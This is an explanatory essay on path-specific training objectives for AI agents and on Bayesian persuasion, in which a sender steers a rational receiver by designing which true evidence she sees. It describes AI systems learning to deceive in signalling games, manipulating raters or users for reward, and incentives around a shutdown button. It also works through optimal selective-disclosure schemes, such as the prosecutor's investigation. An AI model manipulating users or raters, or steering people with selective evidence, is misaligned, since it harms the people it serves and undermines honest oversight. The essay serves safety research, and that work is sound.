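# Steering a rational person with true evidence: Bayesian persuasion, selective disclosure and path-specific objectives

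## Path-specific objectives and the proposal to allow influence through evidence

Persuasion with true evidence means changing what a person believes or does by choosing which facts she learns, without telling her anything false. Economists model it as a game in which a sender controls what evidence a receiver sees, and the receiver then acts. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published the general theory in 2011. It assumes that the receiver knows how the sender picked the evidence and updates her probabilities correctly. Even then, she can end up acting as the sender wishes more often than she otherwise would have.

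The theory matters for AI safety because developers train AI systems on rewards that depend on what people do. One proposed safeguard is to train the system on a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects an action has through chosen causal paths. A designer could use it to let an AI system influence a person only through evidence. The protection would depend on how far evidence alone can sway someone.

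In a simple example, an assistant recommends a product that may or may not suit the user, and she accepts or declines it. Developers train the assistant by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system toward outputs that earned more reward. The reward is 1 if she accepts and 0 if she doesn't. The assistant can earn more by finding products that suit her better. It can also earn more by influencing her, whether it shows her a real test result, flatters her, or makes her anxious about missing out, and the reward for an acceptance is the same in every case.

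Replacing acceptance with approval doesn't help much. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in the post *reward hacking from a causal perspective*, describe a human rater who rewards a credible-sounding summary that misses key points. They also note that the incentive to influence the rater exists even in a single exchange, because the rater has to read an output before judging it. The influence can be large. In the experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people who talked with an AI agent pushing a particular belief moved 15.3 points toward it on a 0–100 scale, compared with 3.3 points when the interface disclosed the agent's manipulative tactics during the conversation.

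*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to change them, because its reward depends in some way on their actions, but that it may never act on that incentive. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that frontier language models did change their behaviour when the incentive was built into the structure of a bargaining or committee task, but that stating an incentive in a prompt was not enough to make them act on it. Those tests measured models that were already trained, so they are only indirect evidence about what a training reward would produce.

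### A graphical test for incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to find out which parts of the world an agent gains by influencing. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph without cycles that has three types of node: decisions, which the agent makes; utilities, which the agent maximises; and all other variables. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent observes the variable before choosing.

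For the assistant the main chain is short:

message → user's state of mind → acceptance → reward

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X when influencing X is a means of changing its utility. The formal definition uses a counterfactual. Take an agent that already follows an optimal policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions that no other rule beats on expected utility. Now suppose that X alone took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the rest of the world responded to the decision the agent really made. Write the resulting utility as U(X_d). The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy and given what the agent observes,

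E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

In words, if the agent could choose its effect on X separately from all its other effects, the choice would matter to its score.

We can tell where an incentive is possible from the graph alone, without computing these expectations. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. A diagram admits the incentive when at least one choice of probabilities or functions on its graph creates it. The user's state of mind lies on the path from message to reward, so the assistant's diagram admits an incentive to control it.

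Because the test needs only the arrows, a designer can apply it before knowing any of the quantities. However, it can't rank incentives by strength, and it requires someone to get the arrows right. It also leaves out side effects. An optimal policy might change a user's opinions in a predictable direction every time, but if those opinions don't affect utility, there is no instrumental control incentive on them.

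Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a recommender that shows posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions and her opinions influence her clicks, so the recommender may gain by, for instance, stirring up strong emotions that make her clicks easier to predict. Their fix is to reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of her preferences, instead of her actual clicks. Changing her opinions then doesn't increase the reward, but finding posts she would like still does. The model has to describe the user as she was before the recommender influenced her, which designers could arrange by training it on posts offered one at a time. If the model reflects the effects of earlier posts, the recommender again has an incentive to change her opinions.

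The equivalent change for the assistant would be to reward it based on a model's prediction of whether the user, as she was before the conversation, would accept. Path-specific objectives generalise this change.

### Delicate state

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, begin by observing that some parts of the world are bad targets for any reward function. They call a part of the environment delicate when it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Their example is a person's political beliefs. Few people would trust a company to write down which beliefs its users should have, and a system with something to gain from changing those beliefs could do a lot of damage.

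The reward for a delicate variable can be hard to write for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of the variable's possible values, or there may be one that the designers can't articulate. The law may forbid rewarding influence on the variable, as with the market price of an asset. Or the reward may be unenforceable because the variable is the machinery that computes the reward, so an agent that tampers with it also removes the punishment for tampering. In all these cases, leaving the variable out of the reward function isn't enough. If the variable affects other things that earn reward, that path still gives the agent an incentive to influence it.

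Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if the delicate state is also what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it by accident. They compare a state that is manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. The distinction between manipulability and stability resembles the one between security and safety in computing, where making a user type out the name of a deletion command protects against her own slips but not against an intruder.

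Whether people's minds are stable in this sense is an empirical question. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions. But they also note that the content that most interests a user, given her present world-view, might happen to radicalise her. A recommender would then radicalise her even if it had no incentive to change her. There is no known general way to prove that a system is stable, although a single bad example is enough to show that it isn't.

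### The objective and its default action

Suppose a designer has divided the state of the world into a delicate part Z and a robust part S, which the agent may freely use as a means. To set up a path-specific objective, she chooses the causal paths whose effects will count. She also chooses a default, or reference, action ā, whose effects replace those of the real action wherever the objective is meant to ignore them. The construction comes from Judea Pearl's work on path-specific effects, which compares the outcome of an action with that of a reference action while letting the difference between the actions travel only along selected paths.

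In the basic version the designer cuts every arrow by which the agent's action could reach Z, including the indirect ones that run through S. The score of an action a is then, up to a constant,

U(a, Z(ā)).

This is the utility that would result if the agent did a but the delicate state took the value it would have had under the default action. No directed path now leads from the decision to Z, so by the graphical test the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z. If the agent will act again later, the designer specifies a policy for those future actions so she can still evaluate one decision at a time.

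Suppose the user's whole state of mind is delicate and the default is a recommendation with no comment. The designer scores a flattering message by how likely the user would be to accept if she received that message but her state of mind were as the default would have left it, so the flattery adds nothing to the score.

Z(ā) is a counterfactual, so the designers have to estimate it. Outside simulations, experiments generally can't measure it over several time steps without further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues propose three methods. The most principled is to simulate how Z would evolve under a trusted default policy. If the designers can't simulate the whole system, they can use a rule for how Z normally changes from one step to the next. The crudest method is to freeze Z at its present value, which works if Z would not have changed much anyway. The substituted value must not depend,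 even indirectly, on the action the agent is choosing, or the incentive returns.

The choice of default can determine whether any single action is optimal. An early forerunner, Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), which formalised an idea of Chris Olah's, used the agent's own behaviour as the reference. In one example, an AI can shut down, press its shutdown button and then shut down, make ten paperclips and so cause its overseers to press the button, or destroy the button and make nine. Its utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, shutting down directly scores 10, pressing the button and then shutting down scores 5, and the other options score nothing. When the button is held at whatever state the AI's own choice produces, no single action is optimal. If the AI shuts down, nobody presses the button,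 so making paperclips would have scored more. If it makes ten paperclips, somebody presses the button, so shutting down would have scored more. The only solution is to randomise, shutting down half the time and making ten paperclips the other half. A fixed default avoids this problem. With "shut down" as the default, the objective holds the button at "not pressed", and making ten paperclips scores higher than destroying the button and making nine.

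Impact measures instead penalise the agent for changing the user at all. Ward and colleagues say that impact measures "try not to influence", while path-specific objectives "don't try to influence". An assistant under an impact penalty has a reason to keep the user as she was, which may involve steering her away from interests she would have developed by herself. Under a path-specific objective, it has no reason to change her or to keep her the same.

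### The experiments of 2022

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in two simulations, both small.

In the first, an agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A long path always leads there and yields a reward of 1. A short path yields 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. The agent can barge the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself but clears the path. An ordinary reward-maximiser does this and then takes the short path, for a total of 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and scores its plans as if the person stayed put. Under that scoring, the short path is worth nothing even after barging, so the agent takes the long path and gets 1.

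This agent still responds to the actual state of the world. When the experimenters made it act at random one time in ten, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident. It then took the short path, since the person was no longer in the way, and its average reward rose to 1.43. To compare the behaviours with what a designer would want, they also computed a corrected score that deducts 11 for barging. The ordinary agent's corrected score is −1, the path-specific agent's is 1, and the error-prone version's is 0.9. The method is meant for cases in which nobody knows how to write such a penalty into the reward, although a designer could do so in this toy world.

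The second simulation concerns recommendation and uses a setting that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. Twenty small neural networks each recommend articles of ten types to users of ten types, and earn 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal and turn up more often. Users are also assumed to become more interested in whatever they see. Every ten steps, the system replaces the worst-scoring recommenders with copies of the best. Without intervention, this process attracts predictable users and makes their tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate but allowed influence on loyalty, on the view that a recommender may earn loyalty by good service. They then held preferences at default values when recomputing the scores that decide which recommenders survive.

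Across 100 runs, preferences drifted more slowly under all three ways of estimating the default, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% added training time. But they kept drifting. Even recommenders that chose articles at random caused some drift, because users in this simulation always come to like what they see, and accurate recommendations speed this up by showing them more of the same. The environment is unstable, so removing the incentive removes only the part of the harm that the incentive caused. The paper presents this as a limit of its method. The simulation can't show how large the remaining harm would be for real people, because the drift was an assumption built into it.

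Both results are more than four years old, and later work has developed the theory more than the tests. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), in a revised version that cites work from 2024, treats path-specific objectives as a general class of methods for removing the control incentive. It adds the impact incentive, which also covers variables that optimal behaviour changes only as a predictable side effect, such as the drift caused by accurate recommendations in the simulation. *MONA* (2025) applies to training over many steps. Its agents optimise one step at a time, with an approval reward added, and the same graphical test shows that they have no incentive to control later states, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. However, the agent still gains by influencing the approval reward for the current step, so if a person gives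 that approval, her judgement at that moment is as exposed to influence as before.

### The evidence path and the bias path

An assistant that gains nothing from any change in the user's mind has no reason to manipulate her, but it also has no reason to tell her anything.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) showed both effects with two small games. In the first, a defender who is strong nine times in ten signals to a potential attacker by defending or retreating. Without any safeguard, the defender learned to defend even when weak, deceiving the attacker. After the experimenters cut the path from the defender's move to the attacker's decision, the defender did what suited its real strength, which is honest. In the second game, a signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and reports a number to a player, who must bet on the one the signaller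 saw. The signaller usually profits when the bet is right, but one time in ten it would profit more from a particular wrong bet. It can earn something only by influencing the player, so with that path cut, every report was equally good and the signaller learned nothing.

The drawback is clear in the second game, where a player who trusts a dishonest signaller still bets correctly nine times in ten, but a player with no informative signal guesses right one time in three. As Sahbane and colleagues say, the method that stops an agent from deceiving a person also stops it from persuading, teaching or coordinating with her. Their alternative, which they call shielding, tests each candidate policy for deception and rejects those that fail. It found the honest optimum in both games by checking every possible situation, which is feasible in games this small but may not be in realistic ones.

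A natural refinement keeps the path-specific approach and divides the person. Farquhar and colleagues do not propose this, and no one appears to have published it as a worked-out training method, but their definitions leave room for it. The single node for the user's state of mind becomes two. One stands for what she would conclude by evaluating the evidence in the message correctly. The other stands for everything else the message does to her: the effects of framing, mood, pressure and plain error. The diagram then has two routes:

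- **Evidence path:** message → conclusions from correct evaluation of the evidence → acceptance → reward
- **Bias path:** message → framing effects, emotion and error → acceptance → reward

The designer keeps the evidence path and cuts the bias path at its first arrow. If E stands for the user's conclusions and B for her biases, a message a scores U(E(a), B(ā)). The score uses the conclusions she draws from a and the biases she would have had after the default message ā.

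To illustrate the difference, suppose the user accepts a bare recommendation with probability 0.30. A genuine, favourable test result alone would raise this to 0.50. A countdown clock alone, which has no bearing on whether the product suits her, would raise it to 0.60. Both together would raise it to 0.75.

| Message | Ordinary reward | Whole mind held at default | Only the bias path cut |
|---|---|---|---|
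| Bare recommendation (default) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Test result | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Countdown clock | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Test result and clock | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Ordinary reward is highest when the assistant reports the test result and adds the clock. If the user's whole mind is held at its default, every message scores the same, so the assistant has no reason to say anything. Cutting only the bias path gives it a reason to report the test result but no reason to add the clock or leave it out, since the last row ties with the second. An assistant that adds clocks out of habit would therefore lose no reward. This is the stability condition again, applied to the user's biases.

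It is hard to say what belongs in each of the graph's two boxes, because real messages rarely carry only evidence or only pressure. A true report of a serious fault informs the user, and that information frightens her. If the designer treats B as Farquhar and colleagues treat delicate state, she also cuts this indirect arrow, and the assistant gets no credit for causing fear even when fear is the appropriate response. If she keeps the arrow, the assistant could earn reward by choosing true facts for their power to frighten.

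People who work with these diagrams have also doubted the division. Ward and colleagues mention a definition of manipulation as intentional and covert influence, and in the discussion below their post a reader proposed to identify the covert part by drawing a boundary around the person that manipulation bypasses. Both kinds of influence begin with the same words on a screen, and the reply was that it is "non-trivial" to define a boundary variable that some of what a person sees and hears bypasses while the rest does not.

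*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a proposal for instilling values in a model from the start of its training, already uses this split as a written norm. Its list of values permits influence through evidence, demonstration and well-reasoned argument, and rules out emotional manipulation and the exploitation of cognitive biases. A written norm can rely on a reader's judgement to tell the two apart, but a path-specific objective needs a numerical value for E(a), which requires a standard of correct evaluation. The strictest available standard is Bayesian and defines E(a) as the set of probabilities that a perfectly rational user would hold after seeing the message, given her prior beliefs and what she knows about how the assistant chooses its messages. Under this standard, every mistake the real user makes falls on the bias path.

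## Bayesian persuasion: steering a rational receiver by choosing what she learns

A sender can still steer a user who meets this Bayesian standard by choosing what she learns. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how far he can steer her.

### The model

The sender and the receiver are both uncertain about some fact, which economists call the state of the world. They start from the same probabilities, called the common prior. The receiver will choose an action, and both of their payoffs can depend on the action and the state. The sender can influence her choice only by changing what she believes, because he can't pay her, threaten her or change the consequences of what she does.

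He does this by choosing a signal, which is a rule giving the probability of each observable result in each state. A medical test is a signal in this sense, since it comes out positive with one probability in people who have the disease and with another in people who don't. The word refers to the whole test, not to one patient's result. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, sets out the order of moves, which comes to this:

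1. The sender chooses a signal.
2. The receiver sees which signal he chose.
3. Chance determines the state, and then the result, using the signal's probabilities for that state.
4. The receiver sees the result and updates her prior to a posterior by Bayes' rule.
5. She takes the action with the highest expected utility for her under that posterior.

The model assumes that if two actions are equally good for the receiver, she takes the one the sender prefers. It also assumes that he can't hide or distort the result, as when the law requires a prosecutor to disclose evidence that favours the accused.

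The sender may choose any signal, including one that reveals the state completely, which few real investigations could do. Kamenica and Gentzkow address this by defining the state as the result of the most informative investigation the sender could carry out. He then chooses how much of that information his signal reveals.

### The prosecutor and the judge

The main example is a criminal trial. The prosecutor gets a utility of 1 if the judge convicts and 0 if she acquits, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor designs the investigation by deciding which forensic tests to order, which witnesses to call and what to ask them.

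Without an investigation, the judge always acquits, because innocence is more likely than guilt. If the investigation reveals the truth every time, she convicts the guilty 30 percent and nobody else.

The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that makes mistakes of the right kind. Suppose it comes out "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for a fraction x of the innocent ones. When the judge sees "guilty", Bayes' rule gives her

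P(guilty | "guilty") = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

She convicts if this is at least 0.5, which means 0.7x ≤ 0.3, or x ≤ 3/7. Each additional false positive up to that point gives the prosecutor another conviction, so he sets x = 3/7. The judge then convicts with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. If he chose x = 1/2 instead, her posterior after "guilty" would be about 0.46 and she would acquit everyone.

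The result "innocent" now occurs only for innocent defendants, so it lowers her posterior probability of guilt to 0. The prosecutor has no reason to let a guilty defendant get that result. He would lose that conviction, and a "guilty" result would become less convincing, so he would have to let fewer innocent defendants get it.

Among 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation returns "guilty" for 60 of them, half of whom are innocent, and the judge convicts all 60. She knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions, but after a "guilty" result, convicting is as likely to be right as acquitting.

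| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Guilty people acquitted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's best | 60 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Fully informative | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The judge's chance of a correct verdict is 0.7 under the prosecutor's investigation, the same as with no evidence. The evidence is real and she uses it correctly, but it only replaces 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions, and her utility counts the two errors equally.

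Two features of this solution hold much more widely. When the judge takes the action the prosecutor likes least, she is certain that it is right. When she takes the action he wants, she is exactly indifferent between it and the alternative, because if she were any more convinced, he could add false positives and still persuade her. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that under an optimal signal, a receiver who takes the action worst for the sender is always certain that it is right. They also prove that, apart from some knife-edge cases, if the sender gains from persuasion, the receiver is indifferent between two actions whenever the signal's result leaves every state possible.

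### What Bayes' rule permits

Each result of a signal leads to a posterior, so by choosing a signal the sender chooses how often the receiver reaches each posterior. The one constraint Bayes' rule imposes is that the posteriors, weighted by how often they occur, must average to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this Bayes plausibility. In the trial the average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If a person expected the evidence to raise her estimate of the probability of guilt on average, she should have raised it already.

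Their central result is that this is the only constraint. Write μ₀ for the prior and τ(μ) for the probability that the receiver ends up with posterior μ. Any list of posteriors that satisfies

Σ τ(μ) μ = μ₀

is one that some signal will produce. The proof constructs the signal. Assign a result s to each posterior μ_s on the list, and let that result occur in state ω with probability

π(s | ω) = μ_s(ω) τ(μ_s) / μ₀(ω).

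In the trial, the prosecutor wants a posterior of 0.5 to occur with probability 0.6. By the formula, the result must be "guilty" for 3/7 of innocent defendants (0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7) and for all guilty ones (0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1).

The sender therefore can't move the receiver's beliefs in his favour on average, but he can choose how to spread them out. This helps him whenever her action doesn't respond linearly to her beliefs. Lowering the judge's belief in guilt from 0.3 to 0 doesn't hurt the prosecutor, since she was going to acquit anyway, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 gains him a conviction.

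To find the best spread, we graph v̂(μ), the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief μ and acts on it. For the prosecutor, v̂ is 0 when μ is below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. If a signal leads to one of two beliefs, one on each side of the prior, the sender's average payoff is the height at the prior of the straight line joining those two points on the graph. The sender wants the pair of beliefs whose line is highest at the prior.

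The concave closure of v̂, written V, gives that height at every prior. It is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below v̂, and with two states it looks like a string pulled tight over the graph. The sender's best signal has value V(μ₀), so he gains from persuasion if and only if V(μ₀) > v̂(μ₀). For the prosecutor, V(μ) is 2μ up to μ = 0.5 and 1 above that, so V(0.3) = 0.6.

The same drawing works for any threshold t above the prior μ₀, and the sender's highest possible chance of bringing the receiver to t is μ₀/t. He can move her from 0.3 to 0.9 at most one time in three, and from 0.01 to 0.5 at most one time in fifty. Evidence alone can therefore do little to win over someone who is nearly certain of the opposite, but it can do a great deal to win over someone who is mildly doubtful and has to make a yes-or-no decision.

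Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender can achieve any attainable payoff with a signal that consists only of recommended actions, which the receiver always finds it best to follow. An assistant's bare "buy" or "don't buy" could be an optimal signal if the user knew how often it said "buy" for products that suited her and for products that didn't.

The geometric method is older than the theory of persuasion. Kamenica reports that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed it in the 1960s while working for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was concerned that American negotiating tactics might reveal something about the American arsenal. The method gives an immediate answer only when there are two or three states, because the graph can't be drawn for more. Computing the sender's best payoff is very hard in general, but Kamenica also reviews a result by Dughmi and Xu that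 a fast algorithm can get close to it if the receiver accepts actions that are close to her best.

### When persuasion pays, and how much the sender reveals

We can often tell whether the sender can gain from a signal without drawing anything. Kamenica and Gentzkow say that there is information the sender would share if, for some belief μ, a sender who privately held μ would prefer the receiver to act on μ rather than on the prior. If there is no such belief, no signal will help him. If there is one, and the receiver's best action at the prior beats all her others by a clear margin, some signal will always help him.

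The margin matters because it means a small change in her belief doesn't change her action. The sender can therefore choose a signal that usually makes her slightly less favourable, without affecting what she does, and occasionally makes her much more favourable. When she has a finite number of actions, such as accepting or declining a product, she has such a margin at almost every prior. A seller whose customer would decline by default, but might be persuaded to accept, can therefore nearly always find some honest evidence worth producing. With a very large number of possible actions, the gain may become arbitrarily small.

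How much the sender reveals depends on the shape of v̂. If v̂ is concave, spreading out the receiver's beliefs cannot raise his average payoff, so he reveals nothing. If it is convex, he wants her beliefs as spread out as possible, so he reveals everything. The prosecutor's payoff is neither concave nor convex, which is why his investigation is partly informative.

Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate the two pure cases with a lobbyist who can commission a study for a politician. The politician wants her policy to match the socially best one, ω, which lies between 0 and 1, so she sets it at her expected value of ω. The lobbyist wants the policy αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed target above 1 and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much he cares about the facts. Both lose utility with the square of the distance from the policy they want. After some algebra, the only part of his payoff that the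 study can affect is

(2α − 1)(E[ω])²,

where E[ω] is the politician's expectation after reading the study. This is convex when α is above 1/2, so he funds a study that reveals everything. When α is below 1/2 it is concave and he funds no study. The extremity of his target, ω*, makes no difference, because he suffers that loss whatever she learns.

In this example the lobbyist never funds a slanted study. But Kamenica and Gentzkow note that industry-funded research often seems to favour the industry. They suggest this may be because the intended audience isn't fully rational, the lobbyist can't commit to not distorting the results, or real payoffs differ from those in the example.

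Bringing the two parties' preferences closer together makes the sender better off, but it may increase or reduce what the receiver learns. The lobbyist reveals more as α rises. In the trial it goes the other way. Suppose that the judge becomes more like the prosecutor, in that she will convict at a lower probability of guilt. He then needs a less convincing investigation to get each conviction:

| Judge's threshold | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted |
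|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 75 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 70 |

A receiver who is harder to convince gets better evidence from the same sender. At a threshold of 0.9, the prosecutor's best investigation clears nearly all the innocent defendants. In the last row, the judge convicts on the prior alone, so the prosecutor doesn't need an investigation and she learns nothing.

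### The most a sender can gain

Against a rational receiver, a sender who can choose any signal but must report its result honestly does at least as well as one who can lie, exaggerate or stay vague. In a web appendix to *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2010) prove that no other communication game gives the sender a larger gain. Their proof covers cheap talk, in which the sender can say anything without penalty, as well as games in which lying itself lowers his payoff and games in which he may withhold facts but not invent them.

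In any equilibrium of such a game, neither party gains by changing strategy alone. An honest signal can replace the whole exchange by recommending each action exactly as often, in each state, as the receiver would have taken it. Each action was her best choice after every message that led to it, so it is still her best choice when the signal recommends it. The honest signal therefore produces the same behaviour, and a sender who can choose any honest signal does at least as well. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) states the comparison with cheap talk just as generally, for any prior and any preferences.

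No form of communication, then, could make this judge convict more than 60 percent of the time. Forbidding the prosecutor to lie wouldn't lower that figure, because she knows his motives and discounts what he tells her accordingly. Someone who believed his lies could be much easier to persuade, and the theorem sets no limit on what he could gain from such a person.

### The least a receiver can be left with

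A single receiver who updates correctly from a correct prior is never worse off on average with the sender's evidence than with none. She can ignore the evidence and do what she would have done without it, so she acts differently only if she expects to do at least as well.

To put this formally, let U(μ) be the expected utility of her best action when she holds belief μ. The expected utility of any fixed action is linear in μ. U is the maximum of several linear functions, so it is convex, and the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function at the average. Since her posteriors average to the prior,

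Σ τ(μ) U(μ) ≥ U(μ₀).

Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude from the model that if persuasion systematically harms the people it targets, those people are probably not fully rational.

The guarantee is weak, though. It means only that the receiver does at least as well on average as she would with no evidence, and she can still do worse in a particular case. If someone disinterested had run the investigation, the judge would have reached 100 correct verdicts instead of 70. The guarantee also covers only the receiver's own utility, not the interests of the 30 innocent people she convicts.

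A sender can also leave the receiver with only her guaranteed minimum, as the prosecutor does. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same in a model of a seller who decides what trial to offer a customer. The customer buys if she expects at least as much value from the product as from her alternative, and without more information she wouldn't buy. The seller's best trial leaves some customers sure that the product isn't for them and the rest only just willing to buy. A car salesman might make some visitors readier to buy a certain car by frankly telling others that they shouldn't. The customers who buy are no better off, in expectation, than if they had taken the alternative, so the seller gets all the benefit of the information.

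A persuaded receiver is on the borderline, so a little more information would be worth something to her. The judge who has just seen "guilty", for example, would gain from even a slightly informative second opinion. However, Kamenica reports a result by Matyskova on receivers who can pay for extra information after seeing the sender's signal. This option never benefits the sender, but it can leave the receiver better or worse off, because the sender chooses a different signal when he expects her to check.

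### When the sender and receiver start from different priors

The judge's guarantee depends on her prior being right. Suppose she still believes 30 percent of defendants are guilty, but the prosecutor knows the true figure is 10 percent and she isn't aware that he knows better. His best investigation is the same as before, because he still has to meet her threshold as calculated from her prior. She convicts all the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, she convicts about 49, of whom only 10 are guilty. Her verdicts are right about 61 percent of the time, whereas they would have been right 90 percent of the time if she had seen no evidence and acquitted everyone.

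She applies Bayes' rule correctly. After a "guilty" result, her prior leads her to put the chance of guilt at 0.5, but the true share of guilty people among those defendants is about 0.21. She therefore thinks the investigation leaves her no worse off, although it does her serious harm by the prosecutor's estimate.

Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, give the general theory of such cases. Their sender and receiver openly disagree about the probabilities of the states but agree on how the signal works in each state. The sender's posteriors must still average to her prior. However, the average posterior she expects the receiver to have need not equal his prior, so she can expect to shift his beliefs in a direction she likes.

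When the sender and receiver have different priors, the receiver's posterior is a fixed reweighting of the sender's posterior q. The reweighting multiplies each state's probability in q by the ratio of the receiver's prior to the sender's, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Because the same reweighting applies to every signal and every result, disagreement gives the sender no new ways to combine posteriors, and the concave closure method still works once the receiver's posterior is written in terms of q. Disagreement does change how likely each party thinks each result is.

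In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put effort into a new project. The project's benefit to his agency is 1, 1.5 or 2, and his effort equals the benefit he expects. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, while the bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. He therefore expects a benefit of 1.7, and she expects 1.1. By her estimate, full information would lower his effort from 1.7 to 1.1 on average, so she would prefer silence to full disclosure.

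Her best option is a pilot study that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, he rules out the middle value, and his expected benefit and effort both rise to about 1.83. He gives this second result a probability of 0.60, but she gives it 0.90, so she expects the study to raise his average effort from 1.7 to 1.8.

In the simplest version of the example, the bureaucrat's payoff is the benefit times his effort, minus half the square of his effort. He welcomes the study because, under his own prior, it raises his expected payoff slightly, from 1.445 to 1.458. Under the politician's prior, it lowers his expected payoff from 0.425 to 0.342, because it usually makes him work harder on a project that she believes is worth little. Which of them is right about the study depends on the true probabilities, on which Alonso and Câmara take no position.

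They show that a sender with a smooth payoff gains from some signal for almost every pair of priors, provided there are at least three states and the receiver's action depends only on his expected value of the state. This holds even if her payoff is exactly the negative of his. If they shared a prior, she would then reveal nothing, since anything that helped him would hurt her. Because their priors differ, she can find a signal from which they both expect to gain, though at least one of them must be mistaken.

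A sender and receiver may have different priors because they disagree, especially when there is no track record to settle the matter. Their priors can also differ because the sender has information that the receiver doesn't realise she has. Alonso and Câmara note that a sender who is aware of this will choose her signal as if the two openly disagreed. An assistant would be in this position if it knew how often buyers were disappointed with a kind of product, and the user assumed it knew no more than she did.

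### Groups that vote

The other exception does not require disagreement about probabilities. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a politician who wants a proposal approved and can design a public test of it. The test can leave every voter worse off than they would be without it, even though all the voters share her prior, see the result and update correctly.

They show this with three voters, A, B and C, who decide by simple majority. There are three equally likely states, a, b and c. The proposal gives each voter +1.1 in the state that matches her letter and −1 in the other two, while the status quo gives everyone 0. Without a test, each voter expects (1.1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.3 from the proposal, so they all reject it. If they knew the state, two of the three would expect to lose and would vote it down.

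The politician instead designs a test that rules out one of the two false states, chosen at random. Suppose it rules out c. Voters A and B each think they have an even chance of winning, so each expects (1.1 − 1)/2 = +0.05 and votes in favour. C knows she has lost, but A and B outvote her. Whichever state the test rules out, two voters are in favour and the proposal passes. Each voter's expected payoff over all the possible results is −0.3, compared with 0 without the test.

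The earlier argument fails here because a voter who ignores the evidence can't make the others ignore it. When the test goes against her, the other two impose the proposal on her. Each voter would be better off if nobody had seen any evidence, yet each is right to act on it once she has seen it.

In general, the effect on voters depends on the voting rule. If approval must be unanimous, every voter has a veto, so no voter is worse off on average than without the test. If approval takes k votes out of n, with k less than n, at most k − 1 voters gain from the politician's best test, and the rest gain nothing or lose. If k voters did gain, the politician could have made the test a little less informative, kept their votes and won approval more often. Under simple majority, therefore, the politician's influence never benefits a majority of voters.

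This can happen even when the voters' interests aren't opposed. Alonso and Câmara give a second example, where all three voters would approve the proposal in the best state and reject it in the other two, so they would never disagree if they knew the truth. They differ only in how much they would lose in each bad state. The politician first produces a result that is good news for everyone but not good enough to win a majority. She then adds a second result that reassures one of two voters about the bad state that voter fears most and worries the other. Whichever voter is reassured forms a majority with the third, who is easier to convince. Two of the three voters end up worse off than with no test.

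Stricter voting rules force the politician to supply better evidence, just as a higher threshold for conviction gets a judge a better investigation. Alonso and Câmara prove that when voters rank the states in the same order and would agree under full information, every voter does at least as well under unanimity as under any other rule. They also observe that a single decision-maker may prefer to delegate to someone whose different preferences will draw out more information. If a judge with a threshold of 0.5 passed the case to a colleague with a threshold of 0.9, correct verdicts would rise from 70 to about 97 per 100.

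A group could in principle do better still by resolving to reject any proposal that hasn't had a fully informative test, but the resolution would be hard to keep. If the politician ran a very good but imperfect test and it came out well, a majority would want to approve the proposal. The minority would struggle to prove in court that the test wasn't fully informative, whereas anyone can check whether a proposal got the required number of votes.

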